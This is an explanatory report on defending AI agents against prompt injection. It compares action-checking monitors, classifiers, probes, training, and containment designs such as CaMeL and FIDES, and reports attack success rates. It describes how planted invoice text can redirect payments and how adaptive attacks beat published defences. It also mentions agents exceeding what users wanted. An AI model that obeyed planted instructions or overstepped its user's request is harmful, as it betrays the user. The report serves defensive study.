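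Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands shown to the 1,053 testers, or 89.0 percent. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Combining auto mode with the testers' review would therefore have raised the catch rate only to 89.6 percent. However, these commands were clearly dangerous, so the test didn't cover the cases where a user's outside knowledge would help most.

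The check Anthropic describes has a fast first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that reasons about whatever the first has flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Because the 17 percent figure comes from so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as permission.

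Wang, Li and Tian object that a model guarding another model can be compromised by the same injection. To prevent this, Anthropic gives the checking model only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and withholds the web pages, files and emails that the agent has read. An instruction hidden in an invoice therefore doesn't reach the checking model directly. But without that material, the checking model can't determine where a value came from. If a bookkeeper asks for an invoice to be paid and the agent fills in an attacker's account number, the checking model receives only the bookkeeper's request and a matching payment from the agent.

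Anthropic also hired a company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded without it, or about two attempts in 2,160, so this result shows little about the check itself. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative. The model followed the attacks in 19.03 percent of attempts with full access and in 5.83 percent with OpenAI's automatic review. If the attacks were otherwise the same, that review stopped about 69 percent of those that would have succeeded. OpenAI has since released a new version, so the figure may be out of date.

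Anthropic compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and another model graded the harm, so the difference may not be due to auto mode alone.

In auto mode, edits to files inside the project skip the checking model, and Anthropic reasons that developers can review them later in the version history. At the firm He and colleagues studied, people were doing less of that kind of review.

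### Review scaled to the stakes

A firm can also reserve human review for the actions that could do the most harm. Because these actions aren't chosen at random, r in the formula must be the share of bad actions that reach a reviewer. Suppose a sorting program sends a reviewer a tenth of all actions, including 86 percent of the bad ones. With d = 0.8, the miss rate m is 1 − 0.86 × 0.8 = 0.31. That is about a third of the 0.92 for a random tenth, with the same amount of work for the reviewer.

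The 86 percent comes from a test by Yan, in which a model sorted software tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. When a rule blocked one category, the model failed to stop 14 percent of the tools in that category. The test counted tools rather than bad actions, and nobody was trying to mislead the model, so the figure is only an illustration. It still shows the weak point of the approach, which is that an action wrongly sorted as harmless gets no review.

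It makes sense to sort actions by whether anyone can undo them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user reviews them all at the end. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still accept or reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before (99 percent) and needed less of the user's time. Since nobody can undo a leak, YoloFS still requires the user's approval before the agent reads sensitive files.

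When fewer actions need approval, each approval prompt can show more detail. The bookkeeper could let her assistant search and draft freely but approve every payment herself, and the prompt could show that the account number first appeared in this invoice and differs from last month's. The software has to supply that warning from its own records, which may be incomplete. The program that Hossain and colleagues built for this purpose detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations, so some prompts would have lacked the warning.

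Such prompts also take longer to read. Their volunteers typically needed 33 seconds for each one. At that rate, reviewing ten payments a day would take the bookkeeper less than six minutes, but reviewing 1,000 actions a day would take her more than nine hours.

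## Training models and filtering inputs

The bookkeeper would have fewer bad payments to catch if her assistant rarely obeyed planted text. To try to achieve this, developers train the model to give outside content less authority, mark that content in the context, screen it with a classifier before the model reads it, and use probes to monitor the model's internal activity while it reads. Screening lowers the exposure rate, e, because the agent never receives what the classifier removes. The other methods lower the compliance rate, c. All four rely on a model to judge text correctly, so none gives the guarantee that a parameterised query gives a database.

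### Training a model to rank its sources

The training material consists of conversations in which instructions from different sources conflict. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an invoice that contains an order to forward her emails. Training makes the model more likely to summarise the invoice and less likely to forward the emails. After many such examples, the model should rank the developer above the user, and the user above anything in a tool result. Engineers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. After training, this method adds no step to the pipeline and no cost per document.

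Training a model to resist injections fails when planted text is unlike the training examples, or when it passes for a message from a higher-ranking source. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct injections but 97.13 percent of indirect ones. The failure rates are 0.01 and 2.87 percent, although the indirect attacks may have been harder. Newer models don't always do better. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's score against known attacks through connectors, which link a model to services such as mail, fell from 0.998 for an earlier model to 0.963 for GPT-5.5.

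Some developers' models resist prompt injection far better than others. In December 2026, Gray Swan began publishing its own comparison of models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, with attackers succeeding 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst, at 94.3 percent (iAfrica, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*). Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Training probably explains much of this gap, but some companies may also run filters in front of their closed models.

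Training on more attacks can make a model easier to attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm ran two automatic attack programs against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 percent and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each program's attacks, then tested both copies against three attack methods that neither had been trained on. The most successful method worked in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger set and in 11 of 40 against the other.

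The researchers tested only forty tasks, and chose ones that simple attacks already broke. But the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. They suggest that an attack program that finds a working trick keeps rewording it, so the larger collection contained more versions of the same tricks.

Their own program, PIPETTE, sorts attacks by technique and gives the attacking model an extra reward for a technique it hasn't used before. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. Ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5 percent of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still broke up to 10 percent of the 40 weak tasks. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86 percent before, so it hadn't become too cautious to work. (On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, that is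 a difference of three.)

### Marking outside text

Microsoft's version of marking is called spotlighting. The software changes the outside text before adding it to the context, and the developer's prompt explains what the change means. The simplest form encloses the text in special delimiters. Another form puts a symbol between the words, so the model receives `Please^pay^invoice^4471` and a rule that text with this symbol is only data. A supplier who guessed the delimiter could fake the end of the data section but couldn't remove a symbol that the software inserts afterwards. The software can also encode the whole text, which makes it look nothing like an instruction but requires a model that can decode it accurately.

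Marking outside text needs no training and no second model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists spotlighting, a form of marking, among the methods Microsoft uses. Prompt sandwiching, a related method, leaves the outside text unchanged and repeats the user's request after it.

Both defenses depend on the model acting on the reminder. Ye and colleagues found that style influences models more than role markers do, and a new symbol is another marker, so style may outweigh it too. The agent also has to use the document's contents. If the planted text presents the attacker's action as a step needed to finish the user's task, reminding the model of that task gives it no reason to reject the action.

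### Classifiers that screen text

A classifier scores how likely a passage is to be an injection. If the score is above a threshold, the pipeline removes the passage or stops. Many classifiers are small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. Classifiers work with any agent because they don't require changes to its model.

Filters can do well on known attacks. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines a classifier, PromptGuard 2, with a second model that audits the agent's behaviour. According to VentureBeat, the combination cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 17.6 to 1.75 percent.

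A classifier usually has less information than the agent. It often receives the passage without the user's request, so it can't determine whether an instruction to log a change or notify a coordinator belongs to the task. Attackers can therefore get past it with ordinary business language, as the ReLeak researchers did with Microsoft's filters.

A classifier that correctly detects an injection can still disrupt the user's work. If it removes the whole invoice because of one sentence in white text, the bookkeeper gets no summary. In the Waterloo group's tests, PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks of one kind than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected finished the user's task only 16.19 percent of the time, Help Net Security reports. Anyone who can write to the pipeline could also suppress a document by adding a line certain to trigger such a filter.

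*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program designed to keep the useful part of the document. After each tool result, the program reruns the agent's next step several times without carrying anything out, including once with instructions removed from the outside text. If the agent stops proposing an action when the instructions are removed, the action probably came from them, and the agent continues from the cleaned text. No attack succeeded in the main tests on AgentDojo, and the agents completed 76.1 percent of user tasks while under attack. The method requires extra model calls and raises false alarms in 2.06 to 5.15 percent of harmless cases.

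### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a false-alarm rate of 1 percent is a problem when nearly all documents are harmless. Suppose one item in 100,000 contains a planted instruction, which is close to the rate in the Common Crawl survey. A filter catches 99 percent of planted items and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 items, it flags

- 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 planted items, and
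- 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 harmless ones.

That is about 1,010 false alarms for each true one. A person who opens a flagged item has a 0.1 percent chance of finding an attack, although the filter is "99 percent accurate" in both directions. In general, with a as the planting rate, t as the share of planted items the filter catches and f as the share of harmless items it flags,

false alarms per true alarm = (1 − a) × f / (a × t)

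With t at 99 percent, this gives:

| Planted items | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,050 | 1,010 | 101 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |

The bookkeeper's 25,000 emails a year would produce 250 false alarms, one for every working day, and a true alarm about once in four years. She would probably stop reading the alarms long before the true one came. If the filter deleted flagged emails automatically, she would lose 250 genuine messages a year. Many of them might be requests from clients, because an injection also looks like a request to the reader.

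A higher threshold helps less than one might expect. If it cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent and the catch rate to 80 percent, there would still be 125 false alarms for each attack caught. A second check on flagged items helps more. If it has the same error rates as the original filter and its errors are independent, the two together produce about ten false alarms for each attack caught and still catch 98 percent of attacks. In practice, both checks are likely to be wrong about the same items, such as a security newsletter that quotes injections.

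Published tests are too small to show whether a filter's false-alarm rate is low enough for a mailbox. AgentSentry's lowest false-alarm rate, 2.06 percent, corresponds to two of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. A developer would have to run a filter on about 300,000 harmless items without a false alarm to show with 95 percent confidence that it flags fewer than one harmless item in 100,000.

A filter that catches 99 percent of what a particular attacker sends cuts that attacker's chances of success by a factor of 100, however rare attacks are in general. Its alarms are a burden on whoever has to deal with them, but the burden is lighter if an alarm only stops the agent from sending mail for the rest of the task.

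### Probes inside the model

Ye and colleagues used probes to study how models tell speakers apart. Anthropic uses probes as a safeguard in most of its agent products and describes them in the Opus 4.8 system card as lightweight detectors trained on the model's internal representations (Anthropic). While the model reads a tool result, the probe uses the model's activations to estimate whether the model is processing something like an injected instruction, and can flag the result before the model acts.

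A probe on the model's activations has an advantage over a separate classifier because those activations also reflect the rest of the context, including the user's request. In principle, the probe could detect an attack with unfamiliar wording if the model's activations resemble those for familiar attacks. It also adds little computation, since the model has to process the text anyway.

Running a probe requires access to a model's internals, so most firms that rent a closed model cannot use one. A probe also misses attacks that produce activity unlike that produced by the attacks in its training data, and setting its threshold involves the same choice between misses and false alarms. In coding tests with safeguards on, single attacks by Gray Swan's Shade program succeeded 0.43 percent of the time against Opus 4.7 and 2.09 percent of the time against the newer Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges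 that Opus 4.8 is less robust but considers it the better compromise between robustness and false alarms.

### Rates with safeguards on

Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and Opus 5 (July 2026) give results with and without safeguards. In the coding and graphical-interface tests, the safeguards are probes. In the browser tests on the Opus 5 card, the safeguard is auto mode, which adds the model that checks outgoing actions. The figures are for models with extended reasoning.

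| Setting | Model | Successful attempts, without → with safeguards | Scenarios broken, without → with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 23 → 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 13 → 4 of 40 |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% → 0.09% | 7 → 5 of 40 |
| Coding | Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 8 → 11 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 of 14 |
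| Graphical interface | Opus 5 | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 of 14 |
| Graphical interface | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% → 1.46% | 4 → 4 of 14 |
| Graphical interface | Mythos 5 | 0.82% → 0.46% | 4 → 3 of 14 |
| Browser, May card | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% → 0.5% | 81 → 5 of 129 |
| Browser, July card | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% → 0.08% | 81 → 1 of 129 |
| Browser, July card | Opus 5 | 3.70% → 0% | 11 → 0 of 129 |
| Browser, July card | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% → 0% | 9 → 0 of 129 |
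| Browser, July card | Mythos 5 | 29.7% → 0% | 71 → 0 of 129 |

In coding, probes stopped about 70 percent of the attacks that would have succeeded against Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but hardly any against Mythos 5. They did less in graphical interfaces. There they stopped 28 percent of successful attempts on Opus 4.8, and an attacker with 200 attempts broke about as many scenarios as before. (Where the number of broken scenarios rises with probes on, the likely cause is chance. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic traces the rise to one scenario that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one.)

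The model can matter more than the safeguards. In coding, Opus 5 without probes did better than Opus 4.8 with them. In the browser, Opus 4.8 with its safeguards did better, at 0.5 percent compared with 3.7 percent for Opus 5 alone. The best browser results include a check on outgoing actions, so they don't show how much the probes contributed. Some of the improvement comes from a lower miss rate, m, rather than from a model that complies less often.

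Safeguards with the same purpose can differ in quality, so a buyer learns little from knowing only that a product has them. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0 percent of the time without added safeguards, 7.6 percent with those from the first preview of Anthropic's browser extension, and 1.4 percent with improved ones.

Firms that build their own assistants may not get these safeguards. VentureBeat notes that developers who use Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's API don't get them, so the higher figure in each pair is the relevant one for those developers. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* calls the safeguards a deployment-level patch and doubts that they make up for the model being less robust than its predecessor.

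### Adaptive attacks on published defences

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker repeatedly revises to beat a specific defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

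For the agent tests, the researchers used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. A language model proposed planted texts, the defended agent processed them, and another model scored how close each had come to the goal. The program kept the promising texts, varied them, and stopped after at most 800 attempts. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent:

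| Defence | Type | AgentDojo's fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median attempts to first success | User tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marking | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeated request | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
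| Protect AI | Classifier | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | Second run | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

MELON runs the agent again with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool calls, they must have come from the outside text. An attacker with full knowledge of how MELON works succeeded 95 percent of the time on Llama 3.3 70B.

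Training models to resist injections did no better against adaptive attacks. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive attack reached 96 percent. The adaptive attack succeeded in every case against StruQ, another defence that relies on training. Training did make the attacker work harder, as the median number of attempts rose from 14 for the ordinary Llama to 37 for Meta SecAlign.

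Fixed test sets had made these defences look stronger than they were. Their attacks are older than the defence, and people wrote them to beat earlier models. Developers often use the same attacks, or similar ones, to build the defence, which may then recognise those examples without resisting anything new. A real attacker would also reword an attack that failed, which a fixed test set doesn't allow for. In the clearest case, GPT-5 Mini resisted all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks with no defence, so any filter in front of it would have recorded no successful attacks. Yet the adaptive attack succeeded against it in 75 percent of scenarios.

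Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios where they could be compared with the search program, they succeeded in all 29, while the program succeeded in 69 percent. The attacks also got past combinations of detectors.

These percentages overstate the danger from a stranger's email. The fixed attack had one form, but the adaptive one had up to 800 attempts, so part of the gap comes from repeated attempts. The search program could also read the agent's output and, for the classifiers, the detector's confidence score, whereas a supplier who emails a malicious invoice may never learn what happened to it. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker these advantages because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break.

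The models are from 2025 or earlier, and the defences had some effect on the stronger ones. Spotlighting reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 percent, and PIGuard reduced it to 49 percent. Nasr and colleagues expect that attackers with a larger budget would overcome these defences too, but they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Most attackers on the web fit that description, since most planted instructions there repeat a few known wordings. However, the detectors PIGuard and Protect AI roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed.

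### Whether the problem can be solved

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre concluded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely fixable. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also conceded that month that it may never be fully solved. The Decoder contrasts this with Anthropic's July 2026 report that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

David C's claim and Anthropic's result of zero can both be true. David C's claim is about whether a defence can guarantee to stop even attacks nobody has thought of, as a parameterised query does. A single new attack that works would prove him right. Anthropic tested one model in one product, with auto mode on, against a particular collection of attacks, with ten attempts per scenario. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of all browser tasks, a result of zero would still be compatible with up to 2.3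 percent of tasks being vulnerable.

The attacks weren't a random sample, so the results could overstate or understate the risk. Professional attackers wrote the planted texts, and the testers made sure the model always viewed them, which is harsher than ordinary browsing. But according to the Opus 4.8 card, the attackers had developed the texts against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic warns that they may not reveal weaknesses specific to other models. The Opus 5 card gives the same results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, to the decimal, so the attacks were almost certainly the same. Opus 5 with auto mode therefore faced something closer to a fixed test set than to an attacker who adapts to the defence.

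Anthropic does not claim to have solved the problem either. The same card reports successful attacks on Opus 5 in four of 40 coding scenarios with probes on, and it cites Nasr and colleagues on how fixed tests can give a false sense of security (Anthropic). PYMNTS describes an earlier browser result of about 1 percent as a meaningful risk rather than a sign that the problem was solved.

People still disagree about how far to rely on such low rates. A firm might reasonably let an agent read strangers' mail and act on it if attackers who adapt to the complete system also fail. But if those attackers succeed, the zero mostly shows that the test was too easy. Auto mode also scored zero in the commissioned test of 72 coding scenarios, but Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 percent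 of a small number of targeted attempts.

Other strong results have had little outside testing. The security company PromptArmor says its new benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, successfully attacks leading models from every provider, and that no other known benchmark does this for Gemini 4 Carbon. But PromptArmor sells security services, and Gray Swan's comparison had also recorded some successes against Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2.5 percent within 15 attacks. The obvious next test for Opus 5 is a bug bounty, in which outsiders win prizes for breaking the current model directly. Anthropic was still setting one up when the system card came out.

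## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Some designs are built on the assumption that a model will sometimes follow a planted instruction, so they limit what the agent can do when that happens. They restrict which sources and powers an agent may combine, which values it may put into a tool call, and where it can send data. Of the four factors, they mainly lower the miss rate, m, and most do so with ordinary software rather than another model's judgement.

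### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is the simplest of these designs. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties:

- A: It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: It can change things or communicate with the outside.

Under the rule, an agent that needs all three cannot work alone. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to provide another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but C also covers actions that send nothing out, such as deleting a file.

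The bookkeeper's assistant has all three properties. Meta discusses a very similar email assistant and describes a way to remove each one:

| Property removed | What changes | What the bookkeeper gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with new suppliers and new clients |
| B | It works without her mailbox or other private data | Comparisons with earlier invoices, replies that draw on past mail |
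| C | It writes only to trusted recipients, or after she has checked the draft | Her time, and any reply to a stranger while she is away |

Removing A protects the bookkeeper only as far as she can trust the senders. A colleague on the trusted list may forward the supplier's invoice with the white sentence still in it. Removing B should leave an attacker nothing of value, but only if "sensitive systems" includes the firm's own mail account. Removing C leaves the assistant mostly as useful, but it relies on the bookkeeper to read the drafts, and people who approve many requests stop reading them carefully.

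An agent can also change its properties during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because any planted text from the web stays in the context. A new session removes that text, unless the agent loads notes it saved in the old one.

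Meta doesn't present the rule as sufficient. An agent with only two of the properties can still give its user false information, and a user may confirm a warning without reading it. Some useful agents also don't fit the rule, such as those that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

### CaMeL

The Rule of Two treats the whole session as a unit, so once the assistant has read one invoice, everything it does afterwards is suspect. A finer method keeps outside text away from the model that makes the decisions. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed doing this by splitting the work between two models. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, developed the idea into a system called CaMeL. Willison wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection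 attacks* (2025) that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution before CaMeL.

CaMeL works in five steps, which TechSpot and *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of the system, both describe in part:

1. A planning model receives the user's request but no outside text. It writes a program, in a reduced version of the language Python, that carries out the request.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
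3. When the program needs something from a document, the interpreter passes the document to a second model. This reading model has no tools, and it returns structured data.
4. The interpreter attaches a record of its source to every value. A value calculated from others inherits their records.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a rule, which is a short function that inspects the call and its arguments and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The system can then block a forbidden call or ask the user about it.

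The fixed program prevents control-flow manipulation (unneeded tool calls), and the source records address data-flow manipulation (expected calls with the attacker's values).

### One request, with and without a planted instruction

Suppose the bookkeeper asks, "Send the total of the supplier's latest invoice to our auditor." The planning model might write this program:

`invoice = latest_file(sender="supplier")`

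`total = read(invoice, "What is the total?", type=number)`

`auditor = find_contact("auditor")`

`send_mail(to=auditor, text=total)`

Suppose also that the rule for `send_mail` requires the recipient to come from the user or her address book. With a clean invoice, the reading model returns the total, 1,840, and the interpreter records that it came from the supplier's file. The auditor's address came from the address book, so the rule allows the call and the auditor gets the total.

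Now the invoice contains the white-text order to forward emails about bank accounts. The reading model receives the order and may well try to follow it, but it can't search or send mail, and the interpreter accepts only a number from it. The planning model never receives the order. It finished the program before anyone opened the invoice, and no line of the program looks for bank emails. The auditor still gets a total, but the planted text could have made the reading model return 8,140 instead of 1,840. The rule wouldn't prevent that because it checks only the recipient.

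The records of where each value came from matter more if the request is "Pay the supplier's latest invoice." The payment is part of the program, but the account number comes from the invoice. A rule can require account numbers to come from the firm's own supplier records, so that the interpreter stops and asks the bookkeeper if the number came from anywhere else. The checking model in Claude Code's auto mode can't do this. The rule also stops the payment when the supplier has really changed banks, because a genuine new number on an invoice has the same source as a false one.

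*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, gives a similar example. The planner wrote its code before reading anything, and the system sent the correct message despite a planted instruction. The recipient's address came from an email, so it still had its "untrusted" label when it reached the tool call, where a rule could check for that label.

### Results on AgentDojo

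Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, which simulates four settings: office work, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and a separate list of attacker goals for each setting. The test pairs each user task with each attacker goal in the same setting and plants the attacker's text in data the agent will read. Programs then check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it reached the attacker's goal. The usual attack presents the planted instruction as an important message that the agent must act on before the user's request.

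According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while completing about as many tasks as an ordinary agent. When Wen and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, it did much worse at completing tasks. They also tested their own design, AgentSys, and two others, Progent and DRIFT. Progent changes the agent's tool permissions as the work proceeds. DRIFT starts from a plan and has a model judge any departure from it.

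| Design | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% | 0.82 |
| Progent | 63.4% | 47.0% | 7.2% | 2.60 |
| DRIFT | 58.5% | 47.9% | 1.3% | 2.37 |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% | 6.09 |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% | 3.25 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent and used more than seven times as many tokens. The choice of model may explain part of the difference from the earlier account. CaMeL's planner must write a correct program before seeing any data, which is probably harder for a small model than choosing one tool call at a time. Wen and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own system. The security results agree across the two accounts, but the drop in completed tasks seems to depend heavily on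 the set-up.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which also keeps outside text away from the planner. Its planner, however, works in the usual agent loop and doesn't have to write the whole program in advance. When a tool returns something less trusted than the current context, the software stores it under a name such as `#read_emails_0` and gives the planner only the name. The planner can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents.

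Every piece of data has two labels, one for who could have written it and one for who may read it. In the simplest version, the first label is just "trusted" or "untrusted", but it can also be a set of people. When the agent combines two items, x and y, the software works out the new labels as

writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Ben and Carla could write x, and Ben, Carla and Dev could write y, then all four may have influenced any combination of x and y. If those groups were instead the people allowed to read x and y, only Ben and Carla would be allowed to read the combination.

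Two rules use these labels. An action with consequences may go ahead only if the choice of action and its arguments are trusted, and a message may go out only if

recipients ⊆ readers(message)

The second rule doesn't stop an injection from influencing the agent, but it limits any leak to people already allowed to read the data. A developer can relax the first rule for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing untrusted text in the message body.

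Sometimes the planner has to know what a document contains before it can choose the next step. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a calendar entry if any of her last three emails asks for a meeting. The planner has an isolated model read the emails and answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and participants into a fixed form, which goes to the calendar tool without the planner reading it. An attacker could cause a false calendar entry, but a yes or no carries one bit of information (a choice from eight options would carry three), which is too little to convey an instruction to do something else.

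Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They compared it with a basic agent that reads everything directly, and tested both agents with and without the rules. The last four columns give the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
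| Basic, with rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the rules cut the share of tasks the basic agent completed from 84 to 42 percent, and FIDES raised it to 50 percent. With a stronger model, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent, because o1 was better at working with hidden values.

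The security results of zero successful attacks depend on two choices. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES with the rules on. Costa and colleagues examined the disputed cases by hand and excluded those in which the rules had blocked the action, the rules allowed the action, or the attack had only changed some text. They also marked as untrusted exactly the data fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. A firm has no such list and has to decide which fields a stranger could write to. If it wrongly marks a field as trusted, the rules won't stop an attack through that field.

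*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both CaMeL and FIDES as versions of Willison's two-model pattern. The main practical difference is that FIDES can change its plan after getting a yes-or-no answer from a document, while CaMeL's program must cover every case from the start.

### AgentSys

AgentSys allows more outside information through. Before each tool call, the main agent must list the fields it expects back and their types, for example a list of names and email addresses. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result and fills in the fields. It doesn't receive the user's request or the main agent's history. The software checks that the answer is in a valid data format, hands it to the main agent and discards the rest.

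A planted instruction therefore usually disappears with the worker instead of staying in the main agent's context. Wen and colleagues found that no attack on the defended agent succeeded in tasks with four or more tool calls, where early injections had worked best on the undefended agent.

A worker may need further tools to fill in its fields. Before it takes an action with side effects, such as sending or deleting, another model judges whether the action serves the user's request. That model sees the request and a list of the calls made so far, but none of the outside text. If it rejects the action, a third model removes anything resembling an instruction from the document, and the worker tries again, up to a limited number of times. The isolation reduced attacks more than these two checks did. Attacks succeeded 2.2 percent of the time with only the isolation on, compared with 8.6 percent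 with only the checks on.

AgentSys does not guarantee protection, because a text field can hold any text. A supplier could enter "Alice" followed by an instruction in the name field, and the main agent would read both. The model that judges side effects checks only the workers, so nothing would stop the main agent from following the instruction. Wen and colleagues tested attacks aimed at this weakness. A handwritten attack raised the overall success rate from 0.8 to 1.4 percent, and a program that repeatedly revised its attack text raised it to 2.1 percent. In the banking tasks, the revised attacks succeeded 6.9 percent of the time. These rates are low for adaptive attacks, but the attacker had only one method and the agent was a small model.

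### False content, rules and side channels

None of these designs ensures that a document's contents are true. Costa and colleagues point out that one of several emails could contain an instruction that makes the isolated model produce an empty summary, which FIDES would deliver. A developer could forbid untrusted text in outgoing messages, but then the assistant couldn't send anyone a summary of outside mail. If the bookkeeper herself acts on a wrong account number in a summary, there is no tool call for a rule to check. Displaying the source record next to the number could still help her.

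*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this kind of manipulated output as one of three gaps in CaMeL. Another gap is that the planner trusts the user's request completely, so if the bookkeeper pastes a supplier's message into her request, the planner treats the supplier's words as hers.

The remaining gap is side channels, which reveal information without sending it directly. If a program visits a supplier's website only when the firm's bank balance is above a certain amount, the supplier can learn something about the balance from the visit alone. FIDES restricts the direct movement of data but not this kind of inference. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing it would practically forbid any outward call after the agent had read something secret.

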